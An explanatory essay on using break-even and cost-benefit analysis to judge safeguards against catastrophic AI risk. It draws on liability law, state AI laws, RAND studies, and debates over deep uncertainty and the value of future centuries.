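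For an AI example, take a safeguard that costs Americans $5 billion and lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would kill a tenth of them, or 34 million people. At $75 million each, the cost would cause 67 deaths. To prevent as many, the safeguard must lower the risk by:

67 ÷ 34,000,000 ≈ 0.0002 percentage points

To pass the ordinary test, the safeguard must prevent about 352 expected deaths, which means cutting the risk by 0.001 percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute's median for 2030 under slow progress is 0.08%. If that is the baseline, the safeguard must cut the risk by about 0.25% in relative terms to pass the induced-death test and by 1.3% to pass the ordinary test.

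### What a company can lose and what society can lose

A safeguard that is worthwhile for society can still be a bad purchase for the company that would pay for it. Suppose a catastrophe would cost society $10 trillion, while the company responsible can lose at most $500 billion, because it goes bankrupt at that point and its shareholders owe nothing more. A safeguard that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth very different amounts to each:

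to the company: 0.1% × $500 billion = $0.5 billion

to society: 0.1% × $10 trillion = $10 billion

If the safeguard cost $2 billion, society would gain a net $8 billion, but the company would lose $1.5 billion. Nations have a similar reason to leave asteroid defence to others. Growiec and Prettner add that AI company leaders may be less averse to risk than most people, and may feel that competition forces them to gamble.

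#### Liability

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm it causes, whether or not it was careful. It doesn't change the gap here, because the company still can't pay more than $500 billion.

Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand put the test as a formula in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A party is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, times the loss, *L*:

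*B* < *P* × *L*

Under the Hand formula, omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of harm, *P*, times the size of the loss. For a precaution that removes only part of the risk, *P* should be the absolute reduction in that probability. If a safeguard's burden is $2 billion and it prevents an expected loss of $10 billion, omitting it is negligent. A court that knew only that the safeguard "halves the risk" could not apply the test, because it would also need to know the original risk.

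Negligence can also give the company a stronger reason to act, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing even if the catastrophe happens. If the baseline risk is 1%, a company without the safeguard has an expected payment of 1% × $500 billion, or $5 billion. Buying the safeguard for $2 billion removes all of that liability, so the company is better off buying it. At a baseline of 0.2%, the expected payment is $1 billion and the company is better off not buying it, although the safeguard is worth just as much to society. The company's choice changes at a baseline of 0.4%, where the expected payment equals the safeguard's price.

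This incentive is weaker in practice because a court would have to estimate a very uncertain probability after the event, and the victims would have to show that the missing safeguard would have prevented the harm. If the catastrophe would ruin the company anyway, or leave no working courts, the threat of a lawsuit gives the company no extra incentive.

#### Insurance

Compulsory insurance can narrow the gap if it covers more than the company could pay itself. With $1.5 trillion of cover on top of the company's own $500 billion, the company and its insurers would have $2 trillion at stake. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would then be worth $2 billion to them, just enough to pay for the safeguard. Private insurers probably couldn't provide that much cover. The insurer would also need to measure the reduction in risk and lower the premium to match. If it charged careful and careless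 developers the same, insurance would weaken the company's reason to be careful, because the insurer would bear losses that the company now bears.

#### Fines

The fines in recent state laws are far too small to close a gap of this size. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The company in the example would have to expect 1,500 maximum fines before the $2 billion safeguard paid for itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also notes that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

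New York's RAISE Act originally allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the governor's office planned to reduce these to $1 million and up to $3 million, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot initiative with much larger penalties of up to 20% of a company's California revenue.

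### What compliance with AI laws costs

Estimates of compliance costs vary widely, partly because they cover different laws and kinds of developer. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that meeting the strictest requirements then proposed for the European Union's AI Act would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a large general-purpose model. For a $1 billion investment, the upper figure would be $13.4 million. The Future Society used the estimate to argue for stricter rules.

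*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites much higher estimates from earlier research, of up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, or as much as €400,000 for some types. Those estimates are for AI systems in general, not the most advanced models. A fixed cost of €400,000 could be a serious burden for a small firm but would be less than 0.05% of the cost of a $1 billion model.

In September 2024, the United States Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed regular reports from developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters. In its response, the technology trade group CCIA (2024) quotes the official estimate of 5,000 hours of work a year across about 15 companies. That is about 333 hours per company, or roughly $67,000 a year if an hour costs $200.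 CCIA still considered quarterly reports too burdensome and asked for one or two a year.

Official figures for California mostly cover the state's own spending. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the July 2025 version of the bill, gives the state Department of Justice's cost estimate of $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. A proposed ballot initiative would cost far more because it would create a commission that could delay the development of more capable AI. The Legislative Analyst's Office expects it to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, and companies would cover most of that through fees, penalties and yearly charges of up to 0.5% of their California revenue.

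Adding up separate compliance cost estimates for California and New York would overstate the total. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, so a developer can prepare most of that material once. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

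The American figures mainly cover staff time and administration. They would seriously underestimate the costs of a law that slowed development, because they leave out lost services, slower growth and delayed medical advances. The benefits are even harder to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is too early to assess in detail how the new laws in Europe, South Korea and California will affect companies' risk management or the risks themselves.

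## What can a regulator conclude when nobody knows the baseline risk?

A regulator who can't estimate the baseline risk can still calculate how much risk a measure would have to remove to be worth its cost. Break-even analysis does this by running the usual calculation backwards. Instead of multiplying the loss by the reduction in risk, the analyst divides the cost by the loss:

required absolute reduction = cost ÷ loss

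A measure that costs $10 billion must lower the probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points to justify its cost. Agencies can calculate this threshold without knowing the baseline risk or the measure's effectiveness, which makes the method attractive when both are unknown.

The baseline comes back as soon as someone asks whether a cut of 0.1 points is achievable. Dividing by the baseline turns the threshold into a relative reduction:

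required relative reduction = cost ÷ (loss × baseline)

| Baseline risk | Relative reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 100% |
| 0.05% | impossible |

The measure has to work perfectly in the third row, and in the fourth even a perfect measure costs twice as much as the risk reduction is worth, although "one chance in a thousand" sounds like a modest demand in every row.

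The relative version also makes it harder to mix up periods. Suppose the $10 billion is a yearly cost and the baseline of 1% covers a decade. Without discounting, the measure costs $100 billion over the decade and must remove a full percentage point of risk, the entire baseline, to break even. An analyst who compared one year's cost with ten years' risk would wrongly conclude that a 10% cut was enough.

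If tests give some idea of how effective a measure is, the same formula gives the lowest baseline risk at which the measure is worth its cost. A $10 billion safeguard that removes 20% of the risk needs a baseline of at least 0.5%, and one that removes 5% needs at least 2%. People who can't agree on a baseline may still agree that it lies above or below one of these figures.

### Deciding between two possible baselines

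Sometimes the plausible baselines fall on both sides of the threshold. Suppose a $10 billion measure removes 5% of whatever risk there is, and the baseline is either 10% or 0.05%. The measure is worth $50 billion in the first case and $250 million in the second. If *w* is the probability that the higher baseline is correct, the measure breaks even when:

*w* × $50 billion + (1 − *w*) × $0.25 billion = $10 billion

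This gives a *w* of about 20%, so the regulator only has to decide whether there is at least a one-in-five chance that the more worried group of experts is right. The required chance rises to 49% if the measure removes only 2% of the risk in the more dangerous world, because the measure is then less effective where the baseline risk is higher.

The same figures can be used to calculate the value of a better estimate. If the two baselines are equally likely and the measure removes 5% of the risk either way, adopting it has an expected net benefit of about $15 billion. A regulator who could learn the true baseline first would adopt the measure only if the risk was high, for an expected net benefit of $20 billion. Research that identified the true baseline would therefore be worth up to about $5 billion, less any harm from waiting for it.

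Some choices hardly depend on the baseline. Gan compared the policy of taking computing power from customers for early safety research with rules that also cut capability research. At baselines of both 75% and 25%, the policy came within one percentage point of the best rule. A regulator who had already fixed how much service customers could lose would give up little by not knowing which baseline was correct. Committing to fixed shares of computing power before learning how productive safety research is also did little harm in Gan's simulations, unless safety work also speeds up capability.

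### Homeland security rules after 2001

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States introduced many expensive security rules without knowing how likely further attacks were. Analysts at the Department of Homeland Security often used break-even analysis. They described attacks of different sizes and calculated how often a rule had to prevent an attack of each size to cover its cost.

A result such as "one large attack every ten years" is an absolute threshold, so it is hard to judge without knowing how many large attacks would otherwise succeed. Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette of RAND took a baseline from a commercial model that insurers use to assess a rule requiring travellers to show a passport or similar document at land borders. The model put the expected yearly loss from terrorism at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion, depending on the value placed on preventing deaths and injuries.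 To break even, the rule had to remove 7% to 13% of all terrorism risk in the country. Halving the assumed risk doubled the required reduction to 14–26%.

Checking documents at land borders affects only attackers who would enter by land and be stopped by a better document check. If they account for 10% of the risk, even a perfect rule could remove no more than 10% of the total.

Mueller and Stewart, whose review of security spending criticised officials for neglecting probability, applied break-even analysis to the whole increase in that spending, about $75 billion a year. They assumed that it removed 45% of the risk, and took as one example an attack costing $100 million, like the car bomb that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010:

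$75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 45%) ≈ 1,667 attacks a year

The spending would be worthwhile only if more than four such attacks a day would happen without the extra security. For attacks that cost $200 billion each, roughly the scale of those in 2001, the threshold is 0.8 a year. The conclusion that the spending was excessive is therefore very strong for small attacks, but for the largest ones it depends on a judgment that they would happen less than about once a year without the extra security.

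### Can break-even analysis settle a decision?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, has made the main case for break-even analysis. Agencies often can't quantify a benefit, but they may know enough to say whether it is above or below the level needed to justify a rule. Calculating that level shows the public what an agency has to believe to justify its decision.

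For example, the Department of Justice issued a rule in 2012 against sexual abuse in prisons. Compliance would cost about $470 million a year, and the department calculated that the rule would break even if it prevented the abuse of about 1,700 people annually. It had estimated that at least 209,000 people were abused in a single year, so the required relative reduction was only 0.8%. The department didn't know how effective the rule would be, but a smaller reduction would have been surprising.

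The example works because surveys of prisoners had measured the baseline. For an AI catastrophe, the required relative reduction could be 1% or more than 100%, depending on whose baseline the regulator uses, and the calculation doesn't help the regulator choose a baseline.

Daniel Farber, another legal scholar, argued in a published response to Sunstein that break-even analysis should not be the controlling test. One reason for caution is that several versions of a rule can pass the test, including expensive ones whose extra safety isn't worth the extra cost. Break-even analysis can rule out measures whose benefits couldn't possibly match their costs, but to choose among the rest, a regulator needs at least a rough estimate of what each would achieve.

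### RAND's studies of AI risk

RAND, a research organisation that often advises the American government, applied this reasoning to AI in an October 2025 report, *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*. In it, Brian Jackson and David Frelinger use what RAND calls a cost-benefit logic to consider what must be true for the benefits of preventing, limiting and responding to AI risks to justify the costs.

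The report's scenarios draw on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, and range in cost from millions of dollars to billions or more. Jackson (2026) notes in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that even the largest would be far less severe than a national or global catastrophe. He expects such incidents to become regular occurrences in economies that use AI, because complex and tightly connected systems fail in ways nobody can fully foresee. Enough of these incidents could offset much of AI's benefit.

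The size of the harm changes what a regulator has to know. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion a year. If each incident it targets also costs $1 billion, it must prevent one a year to break even. That is 5% of the total if there are 20 such incidents a year, and impossible if there is one a decade. The regulator could find out which case applies by counting incidents for a few years. If the programme instead targets a $10 trillion catastrophe, it must reduce the annual probability of that catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points to break even, and no realistic period of observation would show whether it had.

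Jackson puts much of his emphasis on resilience, meaning the ability to withstand an incident and recover from it. The break-even condition for a measure that limits damage is slightly different, because it leaves the probability alone and reduces the loss:

required reduction in loss = cost ÷ probability

To break even, a $1 billion backup system has to save $2 billion if the incident it guards against has a 50% chance of happening, and $100 billion if the chance is 1%. Resilience measures are therefore easiest to justify against frequent incidents, unless the same preparations would also help in a catastrophe.

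In March 2026, RAND published *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*. According to a short description on Society Speaks, a discussion site, the study uses break-even analysis to examine a large national research programme under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

Counting ordinary benefits as well as catastrophic risks can change the result considerably. Suppose a $10 billion research programme would save $6 billion by reducing software failures and fraud. Preventing catastrophes then has to cover only the remaining $4 billion, so the absolute risk reduction needed to break even, for a $10 trillion loss, falls from 0.1 to 0.04 percentage points. If the ordinary savings reached $10 billion, the programme would cover its cost even if the risk of catastrophe were zero.

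Whether a given measure would reach its threshold is a separate question. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) describe the effectiveness of legal and policy measures as uncertain. They surveyed 24 American experts in AI technology and policy to identify the most promising ones. Such a survey can help a government decide where to start, but the government could use the results in a break-even analysis only if the experts also estimated how much risk each measure removes.

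### What official assessments of AI rules counted

Official assessments of AI rules have mostly left catastrophes out of their calculations. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) found no public US regulatory assessment of the value of regulating misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend), mitigating pandemics, or preventing bioterrorism.

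The European Commission published its impact assessment for the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. It concentrated on AI in areas such as recruitment, credit and product safety. It estimated compliance costs for these systems in euros but described much of the benefit, such as better protection of fundamental rights, in words. Legislators added the duties for the most powerful general-purpose models during later negotiations, so the assessment doesn't cover the part of the law most relevant to catastrophes.

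The California legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 estimated the law's cost to the state, as fiscal analyses are meant to do, at about $2 million a year after the first year. By contrast, the state's privacy agency published a full economic assessment of its draft rules on automated decisions, cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. It estimated that the rules would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year, and the benefits it expressed in money came from reducing cybercrime.

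A break-even calculation for SB 53 would have been easy to add. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. To cover its $2 million annual cost to the state by preventing $1 billion incidents, the law must lower their yearly probability by 0.2 percentage points. If companies spent another $20 million a year on compliance, the threshold would be 2.2 points. For a $10 trillion catastrophe, a reduction of 0.0002 points would cover the same $22 million. The law's definition includes catastrophes of very different sizes, so the case for the law could depend on which size a reader has in mind.

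### When an agency leaves an uncertain benefit out

In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency stopped assigning a dollar value to the health benefits of reducing fine-particle and ozone pollution. The agency argued that its earlier figures had implied more precision than the science could support. This was a major change because reductions in fine particles had for years accounted for a large share of all the benefits that federal agencies measured in dollars.

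Critics replied that decades of research link these pollutants to early deaths, and that leaving out the dollar value of health benefits while still counting costs in dollars effectively treats those benefits as zero. The EPA answered that it still considers health effects even though it doesn't put a dollar value on them.

The critics have the stronger argument if the uncertainty is too small to change the decision. Suppose a clean-air rule costs $100 million a year and prevents between 20 and 60 deaths. At $14.2 million per death prevented, the benefit is between $284 million and $852 million. The high estimate is three times the low one, but the benefit exceeds the cost at both, and the rule would break even at about seven deaths prevented. Reporting only the cost makes a rule with a clear net benefit look like a $100 million loss. The EPA could have avoided false precision by publishing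 the range.

Leaving uncertain benefits out of a cost-benefit analysis would hurt the case for AI rules even more than the case for air pollution rules, because the evidence about catastrophic AI risk is far weaker. Any standard of certainty that excludes the benefits of reducing fine particles would also exclude the benefits of preventing AI catastrophes. The analysis would still count compliance costs, so almost every AI safeguard would appear to be a net loss, and repealing one would appear to have only benefits.

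Publishing a range wouldn't justify an AI rule as easily, however. If a $5 billion safeguard lowers the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe by between 0.01 and 1 percentage points, it is worth between $1 billion and $100 billion. The cost lies inside that range, so the uncertainty affects the decision. An honest agency would report both ends of the range and the break-even reduction of 0.05 percentage points, and explain why it expects the true reduction to be above or below that.

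### Can a regulator refuse to give a probability?

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King believe it is misleading to describe catastrophes such as nuclear annihilation or subjection to robots in terms of probabilities, and that we can "talk only in terms of stories". Decision theorists use the term deep uncertainty for cases where probabilities can't be assigned. If Kay and King are right that AI is such a case, a regulator can neither do a cost-benefit analysis nor compare a break-even threshold with a baseline.

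Phillips-Robins, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, rejects this view, at least for policymakers. Someone who crosses a road acts as if the chance of being hit is low, whether or not they would put a number on it. Policymakers also have to choose, since doing nothing is one of the options.

A related argument shows why the implied probabilities should be consistent. A person who acts as if a disaster has a 60% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening would pay $60 for a bet that returns $100 if it happens, and $60 for one that returns $100 if it doesn't. Exactly one of the bets will win, so they would pay $120 and get back $100. Economists call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

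Probabilities that avoid sure losses can still be poorly informed. The philosopher Jon Elster points out that a political scientist could be made to state the chance that Norway will be a democracy in 3000, but that nobody would want to act on the answer. Phillips-Robins replies that poor estimates are a reason to make better ones, because the alternatives to estimation suffer from the same human biases.

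Under this argument, a decision shows only whether the implied probability is above or below a threshold. A regulator who rejects the $10 billion measure because it isn't worth the money is committed to the view that it would remove less than 0.1 percentage points of risk. Others can challenge that specific claim even if the regulator never names a baseline.

#### The precautionary principle

Another response to deep uncertainty is the precautionary principle, which in its stronger forms calls for action against an extreme threat even if nobody knows how likely it is. Under one version, maxmin, policymakers choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Phillips-Robins gives the example of a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of seriously harming millions of people. A policymaker following maxmin would reject the drug even if the chance of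 harm were a thousand times smaller.

The maxmin principle gives no clear guidance when there are catastrophic risks on both sides. AI might destroy humanity, but it might also cure diseases that will otherwise kill many people. If every available policy leaves some chance of the worst outcome, as with pandemics, maxmin ranks them all equally. Its defenders sometimes limit it to threats above a minimum level of plausibility, but setting that level requires a probability, which the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

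#### When the loss is so large that everything passes

Low baselines cause one problem for break-even analysis, and very large assumed losses cause the opposite one, because the required risk reduction shrinks towards zero as the loss grows. Phillips-Robins cites Richard Posner's "minimum estimate" of $600 trillion for the cost of human extinction. At that value, a $10 billion measure breaks even if it removes 0.0017 percentage points of risk. At Posner's later value of $336 quadrillion, it only has to remove 0.000003 percentage points. Supporters of almost any measure could claim a reduction that small, and nobody could show that they were wrong.

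Phillips-Robins thinks that a sensible analyst should discount such claims, because large estimated effects are more likely to be mistaken. The reasoning is Bayesian, which means that the analyst combines a new estimate with what similar measures have usually achieved, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. Suppose that similar measures typically remove about 0.01 points of risk, give or take 0.02. A new study claims that one removes 0.5 points, give or take 0.2. If both follow bell curves, the weight on the study is:

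(1/0.2²) ÷ (1/0.2² + 1/0.02²) = 25 ÷ 2,525 ≈ 1%

The combined estimate is 0.01 + 1% × 0.49, or about 0.015 points. A $10 billion measure must reduce the risk of a $10 trillion loss by at least 0.1 points to justify its cost. The study's estimate was five times that threshold, but the combined estimate is far below it. If the study's estimate had been 5 points, give or take 2, the combined estimate would be even lower, at 0.0105 points, because the larger estimate is also much less precise.

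AI safeguards lack a reliable starting point because there is no record of how much catastrophic risk similar measures have removed. The 0.01 points would therefore be a guess. The result also depends on the bell curve, which assigns almost no probability to very large effects. Someone who thinks a few safeguards are enormously effective would discount the study much less.

#### Proposals for agencies

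Phillips-Robins concludes that agencies should start with a quantitative analysis but should also have to make a convincing case in words, especially if the numbers depend on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. The paper proposes adding this guidance to Circular A-4 and defines catastrophic risks as threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people.

A second proposal is a set of non-binding principles asking all federal agencies to keep a register of relevant risks and not to dismiss a risk just because its probability falls below an arbitrary cut-off. The third is an executive order requiring each relevant agency to submit a yearly plan with expert estimates of the probability and size of catastrophic threats, the uncertainty in those estimates, and possible responses.

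For AI, the yearly plan might be the most useful of the three. It would give regulators a published baseline to criticise and improve before any particular rule depended on it, when fewer people would have a reason to push the number up or down.

In *Catastrophic Risk Review*, Livermore (2022) thinks the larger problem is that cost-benefit analysis begins only after an agency has proposed a rule. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs can then stop or improve the rule, but it has little influence over what agencies choose to work on. If an agency never proposes a safeguard, nobody has to calculate the cost of going without it. This matters most for catastrophic risks, because Livermore expects government inaction to worsen them more often than government action does.

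Livermore proposes that the office lead a government-wide review of catastrophic risks, with at least one round of public comments, to look for measures that would pass a cost-benefit test. These could include research subsidies and new laws as well as regulations. There are precedents. Under George W. Bush, the office sent agencies "prompt letters" urging them to consider particular actions, and under Obama it had them check which existing rules needed revision. Livermore warns that the office is already short of staff and would need more money from Congress.

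He also believes that the government is neglecting measures against AI and other catastrophic risks that would pass a cost-benefit test under current methods. That is plausible for cheap measures, which have low break-even thresholds, but for AI the claim still depends on a judgment about the baseline risk. A review could at least list each measure's break-even threshold, so that officials could start with the measures that need the smallest relative risk reduction.

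### Ways to estimate a baseline

Insurers regularly price events that have never happened. Carpenter (2026) points out in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the federal government has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

An insurance premium reflects both the probability of a loss and its size. If a competitive insurer charged $3 million a year to cover a $1 billion loss, its estimate of the annual probability could be at most about 0.3%, since the premium must also cover expenses and profit. If insurers estimate only what they would have to pay after a given attack, their estimates give the size of the loss but not its probability. Those estimates would still help, because the break-even threshold depends on the size of the loss. If the plausible loss from an AI disaster ranged from $1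 trillion to $100 trillion, the threshold for a $10 billion measure would range from 1 percentage point down to 0.01 percentage points.

Insurers' estimates would be most useful for disasters that the insurance industry would survive. They would also leave out losses that no policy covers, including many deaths, so they would tend to understate the total loss to society.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) recommends using stories in a more structured way. Analysts write detailed scenarios that spell out what causes what, and what might have prevented or limited the harm. The paper opens with one about a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. With that much detail, specialists can estimate how many people would be exposed and which buildings would become unusable. According to the paper, the method can't eliminate deep ambiguity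 but should reduce both complacency and overreaction.

A scenario can become a probability if analysts estimate each step in turn. Suppose that in some period there is a 20% chance that a group tries to build a biological weapon with AI's help, a 10% chance that it succeeds if it tries, and a 5% chance that the weapon then causes a catastrophe:

20% × 10% × 5% = 0.1%

If each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the product could be anywhere from 0.0125% to 0.8%. The $10 billion measure from the beginning of the section would have to remove 12.5% of the risk to break even if the risk is 0.8%, and it couldn't break even at 0.0125% even if it removed all of the risk.

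Breaking the risk into steps can still help, because it shows which estimate to improve first and where a safeguard would act. But the resulting baseline may be too high, because people tend to find detailed scenarios more likely than vague ones, even though each added detail can only lower the probability. It may also be too low, because the total risk is spread over many scenarios, including some that nobody has thought of, and the estimate includes only the listed ones.

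A third approach is to extrapolate from smaller incidents. Suppose AI incidents that cost at least $100 million happen once a year, and that each tenfold increase in cost makes them five times rarer. Incidents of at least $10 trillion, five steps up, would then happen about once every 3,125 years, or with a yearly probability of about 0.03%. If each step made them ten times rarer instead, they would happen about once every 100,000 years. A few years of data on small incidents could hardly show which pattern holds for the largest ones. The method also assumes that the worst disasters are larger versions of ordinary ones. That may be reasonable for software failures that spread through shared infrastructure. It is much less convincing for an AI system that escapes human control, because few smaller accidents might come first.

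## How does the answer change when future centuries count?

Counting future centuries can make a tiny absolute cut in extinction risk worth more than almost anything else money could buy, but only if humanity has a reasonable chance of being safe afterwards. Most of the calculations so far counted only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later, so the loss grows with the length of the future. That length depends on the level of risk, which changes how relative and absolute cuts compare.

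### Bostrom's calculation

In 2013 Nick Bostrom imagined humanity staying on Earth for another billion years with a steady population of one billion:

1 billion people × 1 billion years = 10¹⁸ years of life

10¹⁸ ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

He then considered lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

By this arithmetic, the cut is worth at least as much as saving 100 million people. Bostrom called the scenario conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds. The same cut would save about 80 expected lives among the 8 billion people alive today, so almost all of its value comes from future lives.

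The size of the future population is uncertain. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Bostrom's cut in risk would then save at most 300 expected lives.

### Cumulative risk and risk per century

Thorstad's main objection concerns the risk that Bostrom's cut applies to. To save all 10¹⁶ lives, humanity has to survive every century for a billion years, so the cut must be in cumulative risk over that whole span. If the risk per century is a constant *r*, humanity survives one century with probability 1 − *r* and *N* centuries with probability (1 − *r*)^*N*. The cumulative risk is the rest:

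cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*

| Risk per century | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | 100 centuries | 1,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 1 in 5 billion | practically zero |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A billion years is 10 million centuries. A cut of 10⁻⁸ in cumulative risk must leave humanity with at least a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long:

(1 − *r*)^10,000,000 = 10⁻⁸

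Thorstad puts the required risk at about 1.6 in a million per century, though solving the equation gives 1.8 in a million. Many people who worry about existential risk estimate this century's risk at 15–20%, roughly 100,000 times higher. The tiny absolute cut in cumulative risk therefore requires an enormous relative cut in the risk per century.

Thorstad adds that people alive today have little control over most of those centuries. A single century with a 10% risk contributes about as much danger as 100,000 centuries with a one-in-a-million risk each.

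Toby Ord replied in a forum discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that Bostrom's argument needs only some chance that something other than his safeguard will reduce risk this far. Ord points out that the nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years, so very low extinction rates occur in nature, and suggests that a one-in-a-million chance of reaching such a rate would be enough.

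Ord is right that the safeguard needn't make every later century safe, but the smaller the chance of lasting safety, the more the safeguard has to achieve now. If it lowers only this century's risk, the cut in cumulative risk equals the cut in this century's risk multiplied by the chance of surviving all later centuries. The table counts only futures that last the full billion years.

| Chance of surviving the later centuries | Cut needed this century to match 100 million lives |
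|---|---|
| 100% | 0.000001 points |
| 1% | 0.0001 points |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 points |
| 1 in a million | 1 point |

Bostrom's headline figure is correct for a cut in this century's risk only in the first row. At Ord's one-in-a-million chance, a safeguard would have to cut this century's risk by one percentage point, which is not a tiny reduction.

Dan Keys made a similar point in reply to the forum version by Eevee and Thorstad. In his example, humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 1-in-10,000 chance of surviving the rest of the billion years. Raising the chance of surviving the first thousand years to 1.01% would cut cumulative risk by 10⁻⁸. Thorstad answered that a constant rate can serve as a rough average when risk varies little between centuries, but accepted that it is a poor guide when risk varies a lot.

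### Why a higher risk can make a cut worth less

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* works out the value of a safeguard that affects only the present century. The model, which builds on one by Ord, assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value, *v*, that the risk of extinction is the same *r* in every century, and that extinction ends all value. The expected value of the future is then:

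*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

Surviving this century secures its own value, *v*, and the chance of all the centuries after it:

*v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*

An absolute cut of *d* raises the chance of surviving this century by *d*, so it is worth:

*d* × *v*/*r*

For a relative cut of *f*, *d* is *f* × *r*, so the cut is worth:

*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

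The expected benefit is usually calculated as *f* × *r* × loss, where *f* is the relative risk reduction and *r* is the baseline risk per century. When future centuries count, the loss is *v*/*r*, where *v* is the value of one century. The benefit is then *f* × *v*, which doesn't depend on the baseline risk, because a higher risk also means a shorter expected future to lose.

| Risk in every century | Worth of surviving this century | Worth of removing 10% of this century's risk | Worth of removing 0.1 points |
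|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.005*v* |
| 1% | 100*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 1,000*v* | 0.1*v* | 1*v* |

Halving a 20% risk is worth as much as halving a 2% risk, and neither can be worth more than one century of human life. An absolute cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth one-twentieth as much when the standing risk is 20% as when it is 1%. This contradicts the intuition that a greater danger makes protection more valuable. Ord agrees with the result and had made broadly the same point in *The Precipice*.

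If later centuries are better than this one, reducing risk is worth more, but its value falls more steeply as the assumed risk rises. If the value of a century grows in proportion to its number, a 10% relative cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5*v* at a risk of 20% and 50*v* at 0.2%. If it grows with the square of the number, the cut is worth 4.5*v* and almost 50,000*v* respectively. If all centuries are equally valuable, removing a tenth of a standing 20% risk in every century for ever is worth only about 0.56*v*.

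Thorstad applies the model to an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to remove 1% of the risk of human extinction from biological causes. Using one of their methods, they estimated that risk at 0.005% to 0.014% per century and the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If the spending lowers only this century's risk, and the total risk from all causes is 1% per century, the cost rises to between $1,800 and $5,000, or to between $35,000 and $100,000 if the total risk is 20%.

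Even the highest of these costs is below the $355,000 per year of life implied by the American transport figure, at least if an agency counts everyone in the world. But it is about 1,000 times the roughly $100 per year of life that Thorstad uses for the best global health charities. The spending could therefore be reasonable for a government but a poor choice for a donor who can help people anywhere.

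### The time of perils

The simple model uses one number for both the risk this century and the risk in later centuries. Only the later risk determines how much future there is to lose. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, surviving this century is worth 1,000*v*, and a 10% relative cut in this century's risk is worth 20*v*, compared with 0.1*v* under the simple model.

The idea that humanity is passing through a short dangerous period before a long safe one is known as the "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose that the danger lasts *N* centuries, including this one, with a risk of *r* in each, and that the safe future after that is worth *S*. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is then worth:

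*f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *S*

The first term covers the dangerous centuries and is at most *f* × *v*. The second term multiplies the absolute cut, *f* × *r*, by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future. The table gives Thorstad's results for a 10% relative cut when the risk is 20% in each dangerous century.

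| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
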